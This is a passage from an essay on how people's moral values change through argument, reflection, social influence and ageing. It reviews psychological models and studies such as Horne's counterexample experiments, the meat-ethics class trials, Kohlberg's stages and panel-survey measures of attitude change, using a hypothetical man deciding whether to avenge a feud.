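Fred can infer what his aunt values without changing his own values, so *Learning a commonsense moral theory* adds two kinds of *value alignment* through which his values can change. External alignment moves a person's values towards those of other people, especially those they care about. Suppose Fred gives a stranger's welfare a weight of 0.1, and infers that his aunt gives it 0.6 and his brother gives it 0. A simple version might average these weights, with shares of 0.5 for Fred's own, 0.4 for his aunt's and 0.1 for his brother's, which would raise Fred's weight to 0.29. If he saw the same behaviour but was closer to his brother, so that his aunt's and brother's shares were swapped, his weight would rise only to 0.11.

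Internal alignment adjusts a person's general values to fit their attachments. Fred might grow fond of Steve's small nephew and come to care about him far more than his principle about strangers allows. He can then give more weight to strangers in general, or treat the nephew as an exception. Both seem to happen, since the effects of contact spread more widely among the pupils Rao studied than among the footballers Mousa studied. A model of internal alignment would need to predict how far each attachment extends to other people.

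Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors think their framework helps explain why moral values sometimes change a great deal within a few generations and sometimes hardly change. Values could change quickly if one attachment can change a person's principle covering thousands of strangers, and people who love that person then adopt the new principle. If everyone loves only people who already agree with them, they have little to learn from one another.

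External alignment can change Fred's values just as effectively when a charming recruiter befriends him to draw him into a feud, so the model still needs the test for endorsed change.

### Reasoning from one case to another

In 2012 the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described a kind of moral reasoning that needs no explicit principle. In one of their examples, Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run in Nazi-occupied Norway, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The mother sympathised with him, but she knew the Nazis would kill her family if they found him, and she said they would have to hand him over. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. The thought of anyone handing over Marius revolted them all, and they couldn't find a morally relevant difference between the two cases. They decided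 to save Jan despite the danger.

Campbell and Kumar describe a process they call *moral consistency reasoning*. A person has quick emotional responses to two cases, then notices that the cases look alike but the responses would lead to opposite actions. This makes them uncomfortable. They can revise whichever response they hold less firmly, or look for a morally relevant difference between the cases. If they find one, they can test it on a new case and repeat the process.

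Peter Singer's argument about famine relief follows this pattern. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins their clothes, but don't think they must give up luxuries to save a starving child far away. One possible reason for the difference is that many other people could help the starving child. Singer then imagines other people around the pond, doing nothing. Most readers still think they should save the drowning child, so the presence of others can't be the reason.

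Fred could go through the same steps. He thinks it is permissible for him to kill Steve for hurting people, but he would be appalled if Steve's cousins killed Fred's brother, who has also hurt people. Fred might say the difference is that his brother apologised. His aunt then asks whether he would spare Steve if Steve apologised. If Fred says no, the apology was not what distinguished the cases for him, and he has to find another difference or change one of his verdicts.

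To forecast the result, we would need to know how similar the two cases seem to him, how firmly he holds each response, and how readily he finds differences. Campbell and Kumar don't quantify any of these. The direction of the change isn't obvious either, since Marius's mother could have concluded that even her own son should be handed over. And the judgment of similarity may already depend on the moral view in dispute. Jan was a fellow Norwegian, which made it easy to see him as another Marius. If Fred thinks that Steve's family are a different sort of people, he will treat that as the relevant difference, and the argument won't change his mind.

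Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects that fit consistency reasoning better than they fit the formal model of equilibrium, because a person's response to the first case can set a standard for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents Campbell and Kumar's account of consistency reasoning as one of the more optimistic reactions to such evidence, since the account treats comparing cases as a suitable way to handle conflicts between fast and slow thinking.

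Another person can help someone notice inconsistencies in their own moral judgments. In two surveys of the British public, reported in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, people were better at spotting inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than in their own.

### Do the reasons come after the verdict?

All three accounts so far assume that Fred changes his moral view because of something he works out about an argument, a person or a pair of cases. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that moral reasoning usually comes too late to change a person's view. In his *social intuitionist model*, a person immediately feels that an act is right or wrong, bases a verdict on that feeling, and only then looks for reasons. Some of Hall and colleagues' participants behaved much as this model would predict when they argued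 fluently for moral opinions that the researchers had reversed.

Other people can still change Fred's mind, either with an argument that gives him a new intuition or just by letting him see what they think. His aunt might move him by describing Steve's mother at the graveside, or by looking horrified when he mentions his plan. Haidt also allows for two ways Fred could change his own mind, but expects both to be uncommon. Fred might override a weak intuition by logic alone, or thinking about the case might give him a second intuition that competes with the first. If Haidt is right, an extra year of solitary thought would mostly make Fred better at defending what he already feels.

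Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, replies that reasoning can sometimes interrupt an automatic judgment. She adds that a quick judgment may come from earlier reflection that has become automatic. For example, somebody who gave up meat ten years ago after months of argument may now feel disgust on seeing a steak. A researcher who observed only that reaction would conclude that reasoning played no part. We would need records from the months of argument to detect its role.

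Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, think that pessimism about moral reasoning often depends on caricatures and weak evidence. They defend reasoning from principles, consistency reasoning and *social proof*, which means treating other people's views as evidence. They think these have helped to change attitudes and behaviour on issues such as gay rights, charitable giving and eating meat. They and Haidt agree that the social setting matters a great deal, so part of their dispute is about how often people respond to reasons as well as to the people around them.

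The fit between people's principles and their judgments doesn't show how they reached those principles. Suppose Fred adopts the principle that hatred doesn't justify killing except to avenge a murder. He may be systematising his commitments, as the equilibrium model predicts, but he could have reached the same principle by feeling proud of his great-grandfather and making up the exception to fit that feeling.

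Another case could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose Fred's uncle once murdered a man, and the man's son now wants to kill the uncle out of hatred. Fred's new principle permits the killing. If Fred accepts this, however unwillingly, the principle is probably affecting his verdicts. If he objects at once and adds another exception for uncles, Haidt's explanation looks more plausible.

### Which numbers come from people

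The four accounts need different measurements of Fred before they can forecast whether he will come to favour mercy.

| Account | What could bring Fred to favour mercy | What a forecast would need to measure | What researchers have fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reflective equilibrium | A simple principle that conflicts with his wish for revenge, whoever points it out | The three weights, the firmness of each commitment, the inferences he accepts | None of the weights; Beisbart and colleagues chose theirs, and Freivogel searched for weights that reach full equilibrium |
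| Learned moral theory | Seeing his aunt protect strangers, or growing fond of one himself | How much he values different people, and how strongly others' values and his own attachments pull on his | Values at one time, but not the strength of either pull |
| Consistency reasoning | A similar case in which he would want mercy | How alike the cases seem, how firm each response is, how readily he finds a difference | Nothing; the account has no numerical parameters |
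| Social intuitionist model | His aunt's reaction, or an argument that makes him feel differently | How often each route changes an intuition, and how often private reasoning overrides one | Nothing; Haidt proposes the routes without numerical strengths |

The fitted values in the second row come from *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018). The paper applies the idea of a learned moral theory to self-driving cars, and uses people's judgments about whom a car should spare to estimate how they weigh the features of a dilemma. This helps in modeling Fred's starting state, since a few of his answers, combined with what is known about people like him, could show how much he cares about strangers. It doesn't show how his values would change if his aunt, his brother or a recruiter spent a year trying to persuade him.

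To estimate a person's equilibrium weights, we would need to observe many of their changes of mind. In the simplified example, if we see Fred adopt T1 and reject c, we can infer only that his weight on systematicity is more than two thirds of his weight on account, and that his weight on account is greater than his weight on faithfulness. The original weights (0.4 for account, 0.3 for systematicity and 0.3 for faithfulness) meet these conditions, but so do weights of 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05.

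A second topic could distinguish the two sets of weights. Suppose a simple principle, again with a systematicity of 1, contradicts two of Fred's three commitments, and a messier one, with a systematicity of 0.5, implies all three. With the first set of weights, Fred chooses the messier principle, which scores 0.85 against 0.73, and keeps all his commitments. With the second set, he chooses the simple principle, which scores 0.77 against 0.70, and then rejects the two commitments it contradicts.

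That comparison assumes that Fred's weights are the same for both topics. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether weights depend on the topic, the context or the person's discretion. They also note that an observer could fit many different changes of view by choosing suitable weights for each. A modeller who did this could explain all of Fred's past changes of mind without being able to predict what he will do about Steve.

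## Experiments on longer thinking and moral argument

Researchers have tested the effects of moral arguments and extra time to think with the same kind of controlled experiment they use to test the effects of facts. The best-known experiment of this kind gave people two minutes to think, much less than the extra week Yudkowsky imagined for the man who wants a banana.

### Two extra minutes

In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene had people read about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex on holiday, using contraception. The story leaves out most of the harmful consequences that people cite against incest. Each participant then read either a strong or a weak argument that the couple had done nothing wrong, and rated the couple's behaviour either immediately or after a two-minute wait. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had to wait.

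The effect was small and came from 142 people in a Harvard participant pool. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, repeated the experiment with 347 Czech and Slovak students, aiming for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large. Students rated the behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Among those who answered at once, the average was 2.37 after the weak argument and 2.52 after the strong one. Among those who waited, it was 2.23 and 2.37. The strong argument's advantage was 0.15 points without the wait and 0.14 with it.

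A second replication, which appears with the first in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), had 717 students. The strong argument did very slightly better overall, and waiting again didn't change its advantage. The Czech and Slovak students in the first replication disapproved of Julie and Mark much more than the Harvard participants had, and 121 of the 347 gave the lowest possible rating. Two minutes may not have been enough to change minds on a topic where so many people were already certain, but a modeller still shouldn't build the original result into an update rule.

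It is also unclear which way extra thought pushes people. In another experiment in the 2012 paper, participants solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers before they judged moral dilemmas. Those who reflected more on the puzzles made more *utilitarian* judgments, meaning they more often accepted harming one person to save several. But *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* suggests that reflective and intuitive people may differ from the moment they start on a question. If so, the correlation is poor evidence about what Fred would conclude if he reflected more than usual.

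*Pulling the lever in a hurry* reports an experiment in which time pressure alone had no effect on people's choices in moral dilemmas. People who were more sensitive to reward made more utilitarian choices, whether or not they had to rush. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes work by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as the rule against killing, and left their sensitivity to consequences unchanged. In a dilemma about sacrificing one person, that would make utilitarian answers less common. So to forecast what Fred would choose after thinking for longer, the model needs to predict what he would think about.

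### Reasons against a choice, and a counterexample

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose one of two options in a moral dilemma. Participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. People who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was small and most people kept their original choice. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably.

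The comparison with supporting reasons matters because some people would have switched anyway. Rehren (2020) followed several kinds of moral judgment over time and found that the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons.

Some of Stanley and colleagues' participants were probably defending their first answers. But most people who face a choice between one death and five can already think of the obvious considerations on both sides. If a participant weighed a reason before choosing, reading it again should hardly move them, however open-minded they are. We would learn more from testing reasons that participants had not already considered.

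An example can expose a conflict in what a person already believes. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people how far they agreed that when lives are at stake, you should save as many as possible by "whatever means necessary". Most people like this principle. Just before rating it, half of the participants judged a case in which a surgeon could kill one person and use the organs to save five dying patients, which nearly everybody thinks would be wrong. The other half judged an unrelated story.

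The transplant case lowered support for the principle by 0.79 standard deviations. About six hours later, the gap was still 0.59. Participants gave their ratings on a slider without numbers, so they could not easily have repeated a remembered answer.

A second experiment included people who rated the principle only after the delay. The effect of the transplant case can be expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen person who hadn't read it supported the principle more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had. If the case had no effect, this would be 50 per cent. It was 82 per cent when people answered immediately, and 80 per cent when the same people answered again later. Among people who first answered after the delay, it was 67 per cent, so people apparently revised the principle without anyone asking about it. This figure may be lower because of chance, or because answering straight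 away helped to fix the new view in people's minds.

About two thirds of the participants in each experiment didn't return for the second part. Their first ratings were similar to those of the people who returned, but this doesn't show that those who dropped out kept their new views. Horne and colleagues also mention that some people may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of murder. For them, the transplant case may have clarified the principle without changing what they valued. Likewise, if Fred says that Steve's victims deserve "justice at any price" and then hears that an innocent cousin would have to die, he may only be noticing what his words imply.

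Participants became less supportive of the principle but kept their verdict on the surgeon, as Campbell and Kumar's account would predict if they held the verdict more firmly. But a modeller can't assume that people always revise their principles to fit their verdicts on cases, since the order of the cases hardly affected philosophers' support for a principle in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study.

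### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The transplant case makes people less utilitarian, but an exercise based on Rawls's *veil of ignorance* makes them more so. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it.

In the Push case, shoving a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar saves five people. If you were equally likely to be any of the six, you would have a five in six chance of surviving with the push and a one in six chance without it. Most people who think only about their own survival would want the push. Participants work through a choice like this and then judge the ordinary version of the dilemma, where they know who is who.

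Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. After veil-of-ignorance reasoning, people made more utilitarian choices about a classic dilemma, a medical dilemma and a policy for self-driving cars, and were more likely to give real money to a more effective charity. Huang and colleagues also tested whether anchoring on a number, thinking about probabilities or taking other people's perspectives in general explained the effect, and concluded that none did.

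Veil-of-ignorance reasoning can even overcome self-interest. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people in a preregistered study, and 1,276 in a replication, who should get a scarce ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants ordinarily opposed favouring younger patients, but they supported it after considering the question as if they did not know whether they would be young or old.

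This is good evidence that a line of reasoning can change a verdict, but weaker evidence about where Fred's own reflection would lead, because the exercise builds in the moral assumption that everyone's position has equal weight. The equal chances also turn a question about killing into one about odds. Rawls used the veil to argue against utilitarianism. Fred might imagine that he could wake up as himself, Steve or one of Steve's victims, and decide that he wants a trial. Or he might say that he is not Steve and sees no reason to choose as if he were. In that case, a verdict he reached through the exercise might fail the test for endorsed change.

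### Ethics teaching and what people eat

Fred could also be persuaded that killing Steve is wrong and kill him anyway. Eric Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust looked for a similar gap between moral judgment and behaviour in ethics professors. In one survey, 60 per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But the survey found no clear difference between the groups in how many had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. Ethicists also did not act consistently better than their colleagues in the other behaviour Schwitzgebel and Rust studied.

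Nobody assigned these people to study ethics, so the comparison can't show how they would have behaved in another career. When Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) presented early results from a controlled trial, they knew of no realistic study that had measured how university philosophy classes affect students' behavior outside the laboratory without relying on self-reports.

The full version, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Students read an article on their topic, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute group discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charitable giving.

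The researchers also obtained campus dining records for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, meat eating showed no sign of recovering during the two months of monitoring. The records cover only campus purchases, so some students may have bought meat elsewhere.

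Jalil and colleagues also found in 2020 that students bought less meat after studying material on the subject. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then taught 730 more students the case for vegetarianism, and also showed half of them footage of factory farms. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among the students taught, and stayed constant among students who had not taken the class. This result is weaker than the first because the researchers had purchase records for only 113 of those taught and did not randomly choose who got the class.

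The researchers also invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports that 39 per cent agreed, and that 85 per cent of those later said they had kept the pledge. But nobody pledged in some discussion groups, while 81 per cent did in one. Teaching assistants suspected social pressure. The groups had read the same article, so a model that included only the argument would have predicted much more similar pledge rates.

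### Whether the reasoning causes the change

Haidt's view that people mostly find reasons for verdicts they have already reached relies heavily on the story of Julie and Mark. People who condemn the couple often run out of reasons but condemn them anyway, which psychologists call *moral dumbfounding*. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) re-examined the story and found that many participants did not fully believe that the couple's behaviour was harmless, or thought that breaking the norm was wrong in itself. Excluding these participants left few cases of dumbfounding. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) also explains such verdicts by people's reasons.

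*Reasons or rationalizations* defends the original finding, arguing that a person can endorse a reason without having based their judgment on it. The objection is fair, since Hall and colleagues' participants gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed. Royzman and colleagues' point also bears on the replications with the Czech and Slovak students. If you think Julie and Mark probably did hurt each other, an argument that assumes they are happy gives you little reason to change your mind, even after two minutes' thought.

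Randomized trials avoid this dispute about sincerity. When people who hear an argument end up with different views from people who don't, the argument or something that came with it caused the difference. In the meat classes, that something could have been a classmate's disapproval or learning that teachers treat what people eat as a moral question. Students who watched the film were no more likely to condemn factory-farmed meat or take the pledge than those who didn't, which suggests that shocking pictures were not essential. The film may still have had some extra effect on purchases.

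In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the cause more directly. They questioned 137 students before and after a semester-long moral philosophy course at Princeton, along with 62 students who did not take it. On twelve controversies, the philosophy students' ratings moved 0.26 points further on a seven-point scale than the other students'. The philosophy students also said they relied more on deliberation and less on intuition than before.

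Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but did not change their views more. Oktar and colleagues infer that the course worked by giving students reasons to doubt their intuitions, which partly supports both sides of the dispute. But each one-point drop in reliance on intuition was associated with only 0.04 points of extra change, and the students had chosen to take the course. They may also be unable to tell how they reached a judgment.

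These studies are good evidence that arguments can change people's moral judgments. Arguments seem most effective when they expose a conflict between things a person already accepts, or make the person doubt a reaction they had trusted. They seem to have little effect when they repeat considerations the person has already weighed. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but it would explain why one transplant case changed people's judgments more than a list of familiar reasons did.

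### From one argument to many

Most of these experiments presented arguments for only one side, so a modeller can learn from them how far an argument moves people, but not what people would think after hearing both sides. The Princeton course presented evidence for and against each position. On eating meat and buying luxuries, students started in broad agreement and ended up more divided. Their views on abortion barely changed. If Fred and his neighbours heard arguments for and against revenge, the safest forecast might be that they would disagree more.

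The data are also weak evidence of how fast an effect fades. If the fall from 0.79 to 0.59 in Horne and colleagues' first experiment was real and continued at the same rate, the effect would halve about every 14 hours and almost disappear within a week. But the fall is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the experiment is also consistent with a change that could be permanent.

An average also doesn't show how people differ. A drop from 52 to 45 per cent could mean that every student cut back on meat by about an eighth, or that one student in seven gave it up and the rest ate as much as before. To forecast what Fred would do, a modeller needs to know which happened and how the students who changed differed from those who didn't.

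Finally, extrapolation needs a rule for combining arguments. Suppose the same students took eight classes, each with a new argument against eating meat. Three simple rules agree about the class that Schwitzgebel and colleagues taught, and disagree about the rest:

| How the classes combine | Meat purchases after one class | After eight classes |
|---|---|---|
| Each class removes 7 percentage points | 45% | Below zero |
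| Each class removes the same proportion of what is left | 45% | 16% |
| Only the first class has any effect | 45% | 45% |

Simple addition is impossible, but we can't tell from a single class which of the other two rules is closer to the truth. Their predictions already differ by 29 points after less than seven hours of discussion, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would think after fifty years.

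## How values change over a lifetime

The philosophy courses lasted a semester at most, but psychologists and sociologists have followed some groups of people for decades. They have recorded changes that no argument caused. Fred might be calmer at forty just because he is older, or he might become more forgiving along with everyone else in his country. But these studies have no control group, so nobody knows what the same people would have come to think if those years had gone differently.

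### Kohlberg's stages

In the 1950s, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas. In the best-known one, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons, whatever they thought Heinz should do. He sorted them into six stages, and claimed that people go through the stages in a fixed order without skipping any, though many stop partway.

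| Stage | What makes an act right | How Fred might argue for sparing Steve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | "They would hang me." |
| 2 | Getting something in return | "If I leave him alone, his cousins will leave my brother alone." |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of people close to you | "My aunt would be ashamed of me." |
| 4 | Keeping the social order | "There would be no law if everyone settled his own scores." |
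| 5 | Rights and fair agreements, which can override the law | "He has a right to a trial, even if our law denies him one." |
| 6 | Principles that hold for everyone | "I couldn't accept this killing if I didn't know which of us I was." |

At most of these stages, Fred could also argue for killing Steve. At Stage 3, for example, he might say that a good brother would do it. A modeller therefore couldn't infer his verdict from his stage.

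Kohlberg's core sample had 72 boys, according to Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985). *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), by Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues, reported on 58 boys who were 10, 13 or 16 at the start. The researchers interviewed them every three or four years for twenty years. No boy skipped a stage, and scores fell between interviews only about one time in twenty. The average score rose by a little under two stages between the ages of 10 and 36, mostly before the mid-twenties. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, based on these data, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rising and then falling, and Stage 4 growing steadily. Few people used Stage 5 reasoning, and the researchers found so little evidence of Stage 6 that they dropped it from the scoring manual.

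James Rest's Defining Issues Test, from the 1970s, replaced the interview with a questionnaire. People read several dilemmas, rate twelve considerations for each, and rank the four most important. The usual score is the percentage of this ranking given to Stage 5 and 6 considerations. Average scores are in the 20s for younger secondary-school pupils, the 40s for university students, and the 60s for doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science. Among adults, education predicts the score better than age does, so schooling may account for some of the change that seems to come with age.

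The evidence that people see each of Kohlberg's stages as more sophisticated than the last is mixed. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) had 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students sort statements by moral sophistication, and their rankings followed Kohlberg's order. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein gave Rest's test to 234 people in three age groups and found no clear evidence of a specific order. Even if everyone agreed on which arguments were more sophisticated, they might not come to accept them, just as Fred can recognise a clever argument for mercy and still want revenge.

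### The ranking built into the measure

Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg had based his theory on studies of boys, and that it undervalued an ethic of care, which focuses on people's needs and relationships. If Fred's aunt asks who will look after Steve's mother, an interviewer might score her at Stage 3, below someone who talks about rights. Later reviews found that men and women differed only slightly in their stage scores and in how often they appealed to care. This rebuts the claim that the test gives women lower scores, but it doesn't show that rights should rank above care.

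The evidence on whether Kohlberg's stages are culturally biased is also mixed. John Snarey's 1985 review of 45 studies in 27 countries found the lower stages nearly everywhere, which supports Kohlberg. But Stage 5 was missing from traditional village societies, and people in some places gave reasons about communal harmony that didn't fit the scoring manual well.

Politics can affect the scores too. In 1983, Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked right-wing and moderate students to retake Rest's test as a left-wing radical would, and their scores went up. The students could evidently recognise the high-scoring answers and had preferred others. Rest and his colleagues replied that the test still predicted people's views on public issues even after controlling for political attitudes. This suggests that the test measures more than politics, but the students could still have preferred the lower-scoring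 answers after careful thought.

Kohlberg's team also changed the measure in response to the data. Under an earlier scoring system, some students seemed to slip from Stage 4 back to Stage 2 when they went to university. The researchers used a few of the longitudinal interviews to redefine the stages and rewrite the scoring manual, and most of this backsliding disappeared. They then scored the remaining interviews blind, so the orderly progress in those isn't simply an artefact of fitting the manual to the boys' answers. But by then the researchers had partly defined the stages by the order in which people reached them.

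Suppose a modeller used the theory as an update rule. Fred reasons at Stage 4, has a 10 per cent chance of moving to Stage 5 each decade, and never goes back. The chance that he has reached Stage 5 is 41 per cent after fifty years and over 99 per cent after five hundred. If he also has a 30 per cent chance per decade of returning from Stage 5 to Stage 4, the chance that he is at Stage 5 never goes above 25 per cent. The assumption that he never goes back produces nearly all of the apparent moral convergence, and the interviews are weak evidence for that assumption at this level because so few of the men reached Stage 5.

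A rule that extrapolates Fred's values by moving him up Kohlberg's stages would imply that his idealised self believes in universal rights, but only because that belief is part of the definition of moving up. Kohlberg had philosophical arguments for his ranking of the stages, and they may be right. If so, the modeller should predict whether hearing them would persuade Fred.

### Following people's values

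Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values is easier to use in a forecast because it doesn't rank values. Its best-known version arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Power and achievement are opposite concern for other people's welfare, and openness to change is opposite conservation, which includes tradition, conformity and security.

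Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years and found that their values were highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

Young adults' values change more. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* surveyed 270 people three times at four-year intervals, starting when they were 20 to 28. Across the ten values, the correlation between one survey and the next averaged 0.69 for the first interval and 0.77 for the second. On average, the group came to care more about conservation values, power and other people's welfare, and less about achievement. *Stability and change of basic personal values* reports lower correlations for adolescents, from 0.30 to 0.56 over three years. Some of these differences could come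 from measurement error.

Four longitudinal studies in *The structure of intraindividual value change* found that when a value became more important to someone, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. So if Fred comes to care more about strangers' welfare, the model should probably predict that he will care a little less about power, even if nobody has mentioned power to him.

But a correlation of 0.77 over four years is consistent with very different long-run forecasts. If people drift a little further from where they started in every interval, the correlation over fifty years would be about 0.04 (0.77 to the power of 12.5, the number of four-year intervals in fifty years), and Fred's present values would be almost useless for predicting his values at the end. If people instead fluctuate around a fixed point, the correlation over fifty years would still be 0.77. Telling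 the two apart takes at least three surveys of the same people.

### Lasting revision or fluctuation

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, developed a test for this. Suppose Fred rates mercy at 4 in 2006 and 6 in 2008. If he has a settled attitude and 2006 and 2008 just caught him in different moods, the best forecast for 2010 is the average, 5. If he really changed his mind, the best forecast is 6, and his answer from 2006 adds nothing. The test estimates how much weight each earlier answer deserves:

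predicted third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers are equally informative, as the settled model predicts. The closer φ is to 1, the more lasting the changes are.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years. For 75 of the questions, they found no evidence of lasting change. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. With α at 0 and β at 1, those values would put the forecast for Fred between 5 and 5.2.

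One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were all noise, about 129 of them should have given the new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people seem to have changed their minds for good.

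Changes lasted longer when something outside the person supported them. People who started going to church or to bars tended to continue, and changes of party were more likely to last than changes in general ideology. For some questions, including political ideology, lasting change appeared only among people aged 30 or under. If Fred resolves to forgive Steve's family, we could more confidently predict that the resolution will last if he has also joined their football team.

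The test can miss lasting change, because measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5 and, if everybody shifts by the same amount, the constant α absorbs the shift. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a second method that can allow for shifts in the average. They split the same questions into 536 data sets. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of these and the updating model in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive.

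Four years is also short. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analysed 428 measures from six longer-running panels in five countries and found small but lasting changes on most of them. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, say the average change he found was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They combined his data with the General Social Survey and found that, for the median question, change during the study accounted for about 9 per cent of the systematic variation in people's answers, and stable differences between people for the rest.

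So a good first guess at what Fred will think after ten years of ordinary life is what he thinks now, averaged over several interviews. That average is a much weaker guide to what he would think after ten years of the reflection Yudkowsky described. Vaisey and Kiley warn that settled attitudes can change permanently if circumstances change. Most people in these surveys probably never spent a week thinking hard about the questions.

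### How a country changes its mind

Around 12 per cent of Americans in the General Social Survey supported same-sex marriage in 1988, and around 46 per cent did in 2010. Three kinds of change could contribute to such a rise. People might become more accepting as they get older (an *ageing* effect), everyone might respond to the events of the time (a *period* effect), or more accepting generations might replace less accepting ones (a *cohort* effect). Statistics alone can't fully separate the three, because a person's age is the current year minus the year they were born. If sixty-year-olds in 2010 are more accepting than sixty-year-olds were in 1990, the cause could be the generation they were born into or the events they lived through.

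Separating generational replacement from change within generations is easier. The sociologist Dawn Baunach did this for the rise in support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006, and attributed about a third of it to replacement and about two thirds to change within generations. Consistent with this, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting individual change on all six of their questions about gay rights, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions too.

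We know less about why people changed. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 28 per cent of those who supported same-sex marriage said they had once opposed it. About a third of these people said they had changed because they knew someone gay, and a quarter said they had thought about it more or had got older. People are bad at identifying the causes of their own opinions, but if these reports are roughly right, a model that updated only on arguments would have missed much of the change.

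Marijuana legalisation is a harder case. Kiley and Vaisey found little sign of lasting individual change, so they concluded that the rise in support came mainly from generational replacement. But Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, report that support rose from about 35 per cent in 2006 to nearly 60 per cent less than ten years later. That is too fast for replacement alone. Over ten years, for every 100 American adults, roughly 18 people turn eighteen and 10 adults die. Even if all the newcomers supported legalisation and all those who died had opposed it, support would reach only 53 out of 108, or 49 per cent. Many adults must have changed their minds, and if they mostly moved together, Kiley and Vaisey's first test would have missed the change.

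Keskintürk and colleagues ran a million simulations and found that the marijuana answers were consistent with either small changes in many people or large changes in a few. They then simulated populations in which they knew who had really changed, and tried to identify those people from their survey answers. Depending on the question, they found only 36 to 61 per cent of them, even though they knew how common, large and positive the changes were. A model could therefore forecast a country's opinion quite well and still be wrong about an individual such as Fred.

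### The end of history illusion

Fred would probably underestimate how much he will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the *end of history illusion*, because people seem to think they have just become the person they will always be.

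People may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality using a separate panel that had measured the same Americans about ten years apart, and the actual changes were close to what people in their own study remembered. They didn't have the same check for values, which matter more for a model of moral reflection.

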